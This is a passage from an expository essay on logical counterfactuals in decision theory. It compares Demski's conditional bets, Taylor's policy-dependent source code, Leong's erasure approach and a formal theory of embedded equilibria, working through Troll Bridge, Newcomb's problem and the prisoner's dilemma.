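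We still need to explain why they should be equal, if not by definition. Demski hopes that the agent can learn this through betting, and he tests the idea on a repeated Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. The small box contains \$1, and the large one contains \$10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Suppose the agent initially takes one box with probability 1/2.

| Hypothesis | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
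|---|---|---|
| the contents do not depend on the choice | 5 | 6 |
| the contents match the choice | 10 | 1 |

If the agent takes one box and gets \$10, the second hypothesis was right about that action. But a believer in the first hypothesis says that the \$10 was there all along, so taking both boxes would have paid \$11. The agent can never check this. If bets on counterfactuals stay open, anyone who bet that taking both boxes would have paid only \$1 will probably never get the money back. A conditional bet avoids this problem because it is refunded when its condition is false. Then only bets on the action the agent took count, and the second hypothesis is right about those every time.

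Ordinary conditional bets do not solve Troll Bridge, however. A bet on "no explosion, given that I cross" combines a bet on "I cross and there is no explosion" with a hedge that returns the stake if the agent doesn't cross. If the agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion, the bet on "I cross and there is no explosion" becomes worthless, and the original problem remains. Demski therefore wants the conditional bet to be a basic contract whose price need not follow from the prices of other bets. If crossing never leads to an explosion in practice, the price can still reflect that, whatever the agent proves.

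This amounts to taking conditional probability as basic. Philosophers have already proposed doing so for other reasons. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability, partly because genuine possibilities can have probability zero. The best-known alternative is a Popper function, which Leitgeb (2009), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals*, defines by several axioms. One says that $P(X\mid X)=1$ for every $X$, and another that

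$$P(X\cap Y\mid Z)=P(X\mid Z)\,P(Y\mid X\cap Z).$$

Here $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are sets of possible worlds. If $X$ has positive probability, these functions agree with the ratio. They also allow conditions with probability zero, so an agent that is certain to take the \$5 bill can still have a definite expectation about the \$10 bill.

They do not help an observer who knows what a program returns. If the program returns X, no possible world is one in which it returns Y, so the condition is the empty set $\emptyset$. Putting $Z=\emptyset$ into the axiom, with $\emptyset$ also in place of $Y$, gives

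$$P(\emptyset\mid\emptyset)=P(X\mid\emptyset)\,P(\emptyset\mid\emptyset),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(X\mid\emptyset)=1$$

for every $X$. Conditional on the program returning Y, every outcome is certain, including outcomes that exclude each other. Vacuous truth has returned as vacuous certainty.

Popper functions also don't allow the agent to cross the bridge. If the agent gives crossing a positive probability and proves that crossing leads to an explosion, the ratio formula applies and makes the explosion certain given crossing. Demski has to reject the formula even when it doesn't divide by zero, which he acknowledges is probably more radical than what philosophers usually do.

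Demski has not yet built a system that does this. He recalls that someone may have worked out basic conditional bets for logical induction, but he and two colleagues could not quickly reconstruct the method, and he suspects that it would have followed the troublesome proofs anyway. He has not shown that an agent using such bets would learn to match its counterfactual expectations to its conditional ones, or that it would do well on other decision problems. The agent would probably still need the chicken rule, because if it never takes an action, every bet on that action is refunded and nothing determines the price. Demski expects the rule to be harmless here, since the agent could still cross for a good reason.

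If the mathematics works out, the agent will have reliable expectations about actions it sometimes takes in similar situations. The robot that ran once and returned X is a harder case, because an observer who knows its output would get a refund on every bet about Y. Two observers could therefore disagree completely about what Y would have led to, and neither would lose money.

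## Supposing a different agent instead of a different output

Taylor's other proposal lets an observer consistently suppose that the robot took Y. If it had, it would have been running a different program, say B, instead of A, and it would have found B when it read its source code. A still returns X on the robot's observations, just as 7 + 5 is still 12. On this view, the original puzzle's mistake was to change the robot's action without changing the code it had read.

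Taylor calls this policy-dependent source code. A policy maps observations to actions. Several programs can compute the same policy, but each program computes only one. Let $c(\pi)$ be the program that the robot would have if its policy were $\pi$. If we ignore its other observations, the robot reads $c(\pi)$ and does $\pi(c(\pi))$. For its actual policy $\pi_0$, we have $c(\pi_0)=A$ and $\pi_0(A)=X$. Consider any policy $\pi_1$ that would have led it to take Y. If $c(\pi_1)$ were also A, $\pi_1$ would be the same policy as $\pi_0$, and the robot would have taken X. So $c(\pi_1)$ is a different program, and there is no contradiction.

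Supposing a policy that returns Y on reading A doesn't guarantee that the robot does Y, because a robot with that policy never reads A. If its program is B, it reads B, and its action depends on what the policy returns then, which might be X.

We normally assume that what an agent has observed by a certain time depends only on what it did before then. Taylor calls this assumption linear interactive causality and gives it up. Under Taylor's proposal, the code that the robot reads depends on its whole policy, including what it does after reading. The proposal therefore fits best with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent pays the \$10 because paying is the better policy. Observers can also ask the same question about Y whether or not they have run A. They ask how a robot with a different program would have done.

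Demski objects that the idea of a policy already relies on counterfactuals, since it includes what the agent would do on observations it never makes. Taylor replies, and Demski accepts, that what a program returns on a given sensory input is a mathematical fact, whether or not the program ever receives that input.

Taylor also expects policy-dependent source code to make the chicken rule unnecessary. A spurious proof starts from the agent's program and shows that the agent will not take the \$10 bill. But an agent that accepts Taylor's view thinks it would have had a different program if it had taken the \$10, so it can't use the proof to infer what it would have received.

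### How far back the difference goes

If the robot had been running B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Demski asks whether Taylor has only moved the contradiction earlier, so that the new program conflicts with the process that produced it. One could instead keep the program and imagine that it ran differently.

Taylor accepts that the change extends into the past. A robot that finds it is running B should expect to learn that its programmers wrote B. The chain of earlier changes might end in different initial conditions, different laws of physics, a different random event or a different answer to the question of which robot it is. An observer who knows the past and the laws is then back to choosing between Dorr's answer and Lewis's, though both at least describe possible worlds.

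One reader suggests changing the robot's program as little as possible. The new program, A′, would be exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of the idea but warns that some changes, such as adding a special exception, are "stupid", so a troll like the one at the bridge might punish them. Even this change has a history, because somebody must have added the exception.

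Taylor grants that the theory is unfinished. One difficulty, Demski points out, is that an agent that ignores everything it has learned, including mathematics, has no good reason to trust its beliefs about which program goes with which policy. Taylor would have the agent ignore its observations but keep what it has worked out by reasoning. Demski partly likes this answer, but it feels wrong to him to treat uncertainty about mathematics so differently from uncertainty about the world.

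### The agent that keeps going right

Demski's main objection is that a world with a different agent might differ from ours in other ways too. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path, which pays 10, and a right path, which pays 5. Its program goes left. To evaluate the right path, the agent has to imagine having a program that goes right despite everything it has learned. Demski thinks the most probable world with such a program might be very unlike ours. Programs that fail this easy test might exist mostly in worlds where the test rarely comes up and the right path usually pays 100. Even if the agent gives that payment a probability of only 0.1, it values going right at $0.1\times100+0.9\times5=14.5$. This is more than the 10 it expects from going left, so it goes right and gets 5.

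Taylor first replies that the alternative is no better, because it is also strange to suppose that a program known to maximise reward goes right when left is obviously better. An agent that plans to go right on its hundredth turn should instead expect to find that its program does not simply maximise reward.

Demski then considers programs with built-in exceptions. For each number $N$, let program $N$ go left unless at least $N$ turns have passed and it has gone right on at most $1/N$ of them, in which case it goes right. Suppose the worlds that produce such programs vary widely, and about one in ten is much better than anything the real world offers. We would expect about one of the first ten programs to be in such a world. Suppose it is program 10.

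Whenever the real agent has gone right on no more than a tenth of its turns, program 10 would go right. If the real agent goes left then, it shows that it is not program 10 and so does not live in the good world, which makes going right look attractive. Demski describes the agent as copying a lucky version of itself because doing anything else would prove that it was unlucky. Once it has gone right often enough, it goes left until the proportion drops to a tenth again. It never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time, and it averages about 9.5 per turn when it could have had 10.

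Demski admits that he is reasoning loosely here, and Taylor has not specified a decision procedure for him to test. The good world must also offer its rewards somewhere other than on the right path, or a few payments of 5 would rule it out.

Taylor answers by distinguishing two things we might mean by an agent's utility function. One is the agent's working idea of what it values, which it uses to choose a policy. The other is whatever function its behaviour in fact maximises, if there is one. Suppose that, by its working idea, going left is better. If it went right on the tenth turn, there would be three possible explanations:

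1. Going right maximises the working idea after all.
2. The agent maximises something else.
3. The agent does not maximise anything.

If we suppose that the same program had a different output, we must accept the first explanation, which Taylor considers the strangest. Under the other two, going right is evidence about the agent's origins, because agents with complicated values probably come from different processes than agents with simple ones. Taylor compares this to the smoking lesion problem and expects the theory to have much in common with EDT, since in both, what kind of agent one is follows from one's policy.

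Demski found the idea more plausible after this explanation, but he still expected it to fail in the way he had described. His objection stands even if he grants that an agent with odd values is less strange than a maximiser that fails to maximise, because he was objecting that the rewards in the odd agent's world are irrelevant to a choice in this one.

### Choosing what to forget

Leong, a LessWrong writer, also wants every imagined alternative to be consistent. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong first separates two kinds of problem. In an external problem, someone outside the situation compares agents that might be in it and asks which decision brings the most utility. In a reflective problem, an agent that knows its own source code considers its own decision. If it knows that it maximises utility and there are no ties, only one option is consistent with what it knows, so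 the question of what it should do has a trivial answer.

Leong constructs alternatives by changing parts of a causal model of the world to make other consistent models, called raw counterfactuals. As a shortcut, CDT changes only the decision. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means imagining someone who has always been the kind of person who defects but who then, as if by magic, cooperates. The shortcut usually gives the same answer as a fully consistent model with much less work. It fails in Newcomb's problem, where a consistent model with a different choice must also include a different earlier self, and therefore a different prediction.

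FDT does change the prediction, but it requires supposing that a function $f$ returns $b$ on an input $x$ when it really returns $a$. Leong would instead replace $f$ with another function $f'$ that does return $b$, both in the agent and in every process that depends on the agent's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares had trouble with a similar idea because their predictor had modelled the agent's actual function. In Leong's alternative world, the predictor has modelled $f'$, so this problem doesn't arise. But Leong leaves open how closely $f'$ must resemble $f$.

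Ordinary Newcomb is straightforward as an external problem. There is a consistent world where the agent takes one box and gets \$1,000,000, and another where it takes both and gets \$1,000. Leong uses the transparent-box version with a perfect predictor to show what to do when only one option is consistent. Once the agent sees the million, we know it will take only one box.

Leong's remedy is to erase information until more than one option is consistent. We forget what the agent decides, which means that we must also forget that the million is there. Two possibilities remain:

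| What the agent would do on seeing the million | What the predictor has put in the box | What it takes | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one box | \$1,000,000 | one box | \$1,000,000 |
| take both boxes | nothing | both boxes | \$1,000 |

Taking one box is now clearly better. But the question has changed slightly, from how well an agent does after seeing the million to how well it does regardless of what it sees.

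The second row also raises a problem. The predictor has to work out what this agent would do on seeing the million, but no such agent can ever see it. Leong suggests that the predictor consider how the agent's program responds to an input that represents the situation. A program can have a definite response to "the box is full" even if the box could never be full when that program is choosing.

We can erase too much about the agent. Suppose an agent that takes one box is later offered a choice between \$1,000 and \$2,000, while one that takes both is offered a choice between nothing and \$10,000,000. If we forget that the agent maximises utility, one-boxing no longer has a single value, because some one-boxers will later choose the smaller amount. Leong therefore combines the three possible decisions into a single policy. The best policy that takes one box earns \$1,002,000, and the best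 that takes both earns \$10,001,000.

The same method handles the 5-and-10 problem. We forget everything about the agent except that it takes the \$5 bill with some probability $p$ and the \$10 bill otherwise. Its expected payoff is $5p+10(1-p)=10-5p$, which is highest when $p$ is 0. The agent doesn't have to take a bill at random for us to find this out. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent behave as though it had forgotten its own program.

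Forgetting in this way amounts to replacing the agent with others, as in Fallenstein's physical comparisons, so it has similar limits. It works best when the reward depends only on what the agent does or what others predict it will do. Leong calls such problems fair, unlike one that rewards only agents that always choose the alphabetically first option. A problem may also be fair if short and long programs earn different rewards, as long as one program could work out all the rewards and then either stop at once or keep running.

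### Acting in a situation that cannot arise

Leong claims that a rule for what to forget would give us counterfactuals about programs without further work. Demski doubts that erasure simplifies the problem very much, because there are so many ways to forget that finding the rule may be just as hard.

He also rejects Leong's starting point, that an agent with one consistent option has only a trivial decision to make. In the transparent-box problem, an agent that sees the million can infer that it will take one box. We can still say that a follower of CDT would take both boxes, which is why it never sees the million. So what an agent would do in an impossible situation can determine which situations are possible.

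Demski gives another example, in which a perfect predictor cooks the agent dinner. It serves only dishes that it predicts the agent will eat, and if there are none, it serves nothing. An agent that finds a disgusting pudding on its plate can infer that it will eat the pudding. Even so, it should be an agent that would refuse, because then the predictor would never serve the pudding. Saying that eating is the agent's only consistent option overlooks this reason for refusing.

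Leong responds that we should judge an agent by whether it can get into a situation, and that a program's response to an input is enough for that. Demski thinks this is nearly his own view, but he objects to the word "input" because the agent's own reasoning may reveal its action. An agent with the chicken rule would take an action it had proved it would not take, although it never finds such a proof.

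They also disagree about who needs the counterfactuals. Leong wants a standard by which an outside evaluator could judge whether an agent chose well, and asks how that evaluator should decide which impossible actions to consider. Demski answers that the agent's program already contains a list of possible outputs, so the hard part is working out where each would lead. He imagines a designer who has to build an agent to fill a gap in a given world. Once the agent is in place, the world is complete, and the agent has to reason well about its own options without anyone first erasing its knowledge.

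### An unchosen action as a sign of another universe

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give a formal theory in which supposing a different action can mean supposing a different universe. They define a universe $\lambda$ as a probability distribution over sequences of actions and percepts, where a percept is what the agent observes, including its reward. A universe therefore includes the agent itself. The agent gives each universe a weight $w(\lambda)$ and makes predictions with the weighted average $\rho$. When it considers taking action $a$ after history $h$, it changes the weights as if it had seen itself take that action:

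$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)},\qquad \rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a).$$

Here $e$ is the next percept. Considering $a$ gives more weight to universes where the agent was likely to take that action. If every universe is deterministic, it eliminates those in which the agent does something else. Meulemans and colleagues say such agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. Their approach is based on EDT, so the action again needs a probability above zero.

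For the deciding agent, they assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that $\rho$ gives every action a positive probability after every history. This holds if the agent gives some weight to a universe where everything happens at random. An observer who knows the actual universe $\mu$ cannot rely on this assumption, because a deterministic agent in $\mu$ takes its unchosen actions with probability zero.

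A conditional completion fills the gap with a limit. We choose distributions $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ that each have a grain of uncertainty and that converge to $\mu$. We then define

$$\mu(e\mid h,a)=\lim_{r\to\infty}\mu_r(e\mid h,a).$$

Different sequences can lead to different answers. To choose one, Meulemans and colleagues specify a set of allowed universes and a probability distribution $q$ over them, which all the agents know. They then mix a shrinking amount of $q$ into the actual universe:

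$$\mu_r=(1-\varepsilon_r)\,\mu+\varepsilon_r\,q,\qquad \varepsilon_r\to0.$$

If $\mu$ gives the history and action a positive probability, the effect of $q$ disappears in the limit. If $\mu$ gives them probability zero, only $q$ contributes, and for every $r$

$$\mu_r(e\mid h,a)=\frac{\varepsilon_r\,q(h,a,e)}{\varepsilon_r\,q(h,a)}=q(e\mid h,a).$$

The action the agent takes keeps its actual consequences, while an action it doesn't take is evidence that the agent is in another universe, and $q$ determines what to expect there.

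An embedded equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, that together produce an allowed universe. Each policy must also be the best for its agent according to this completed distribution. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, each policy only has to be the best if the other agents' policies stay the same.

Consider one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that both players in fact cooperate, and that $q$ assigns these probabilities:

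| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Player defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Cooperating yields its actual payoff of 2. Defecting has probability zero in the actual universe, so the player uses $q$, under which the other player also defects with probability $0.4/0.5=0.8$. Defecting is worth $0.8\times1+0.2\times3=1.4$. The same holds for the other player, so mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual defection is not an embedded equilibrium with this $q$, because it yields 1, while cooperating would be worth $0.8\times2=1.6$.

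The result depends heavily on $q$. If $q$ gives all four combinations probability 0.25, defecting is worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$, the same as cooperating. But if the players' choices are unconnected and the other player is certain to cooperate, we would expect defecting to yield 3. Switching to this $q$ discards what we knew about the other player. Whoever chooses $q$ must build in everything that should stay the same, much as Leong must decide what not to erase.

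### How agents might come to cooperate, and what the theorems assume

Meulemans and colleagues also show how an agent could learn that its choices are linked to another's. Two identical agents play the dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. At first, each gives probability $\alpha$ to the other being an exact copy. Otherwise, it treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a range of deterministic policies. Let $m_k$ be the probability that such a policy defects in the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who does the same. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

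$$c=\frac{\alpha m_k}{\alpha m_k+(1-\alpha)m_k^2}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m_k}.$$

Let $x$ be the probability that an independent opponent cooperates next. Cooperating is worth $2c+2(1-c)x$, and defecting is worth $1+2(1-c)x$. The agent therefore cooperates when $c>1/2$, which is equivalent to

$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}.$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.2 and that $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probability that the other agent is a copy rises to about 0.33, then 0.45, then 0.56, so both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth. If $m_k$ never fell below 0.25, they would defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high $\alpha$ on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents needs only about half as long a description as one with two different agents.

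Their general theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which every agent sees all the actions and knows its own rewards. It assumes the grain of uncertainty and also a grain of truth, which means that for some constant $C>0$,

$$\rho(h)\ge C\,\mu(h)\qquad\text{for every history } h.$$

The agents then come as close as we like to a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each does what is best according to its own beliefs and those beliefs match what happens. To show that the agents' behaviour also approaches an embedded equilibrium, Meulemans and colleagues further assume that all the agents use the same $\rho$.

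The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the actual universe contains the agents, whose policies depend on $\rho$. If we change $\rho$ to cover the universe better, we may change the universe. Meulemans and colleagues find a large class of universes that meets the condition, but only by giving programs access to idealised oracles, which play a role similar to a halting oracle's.

The assumption partly answers Demski. If it holds, an agent's predictions about the actions it actually takes become accurate, so an agent that kept going right would eventually stop expecting an unusually good world. But its predictions about what would happen if it went left on those turns could still be wrong.

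This gap becomes much larger when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn what their rewards are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies can then form a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. An agent may believe that departing from its policy would be disastrous, and because it never does so, it never sees evidence to the contrary. Even a policy of always taking the \$5 bill can be part of such an equilibrium, if the agent believes that it takes the \$10 bill only in universes where that bill is worthless.
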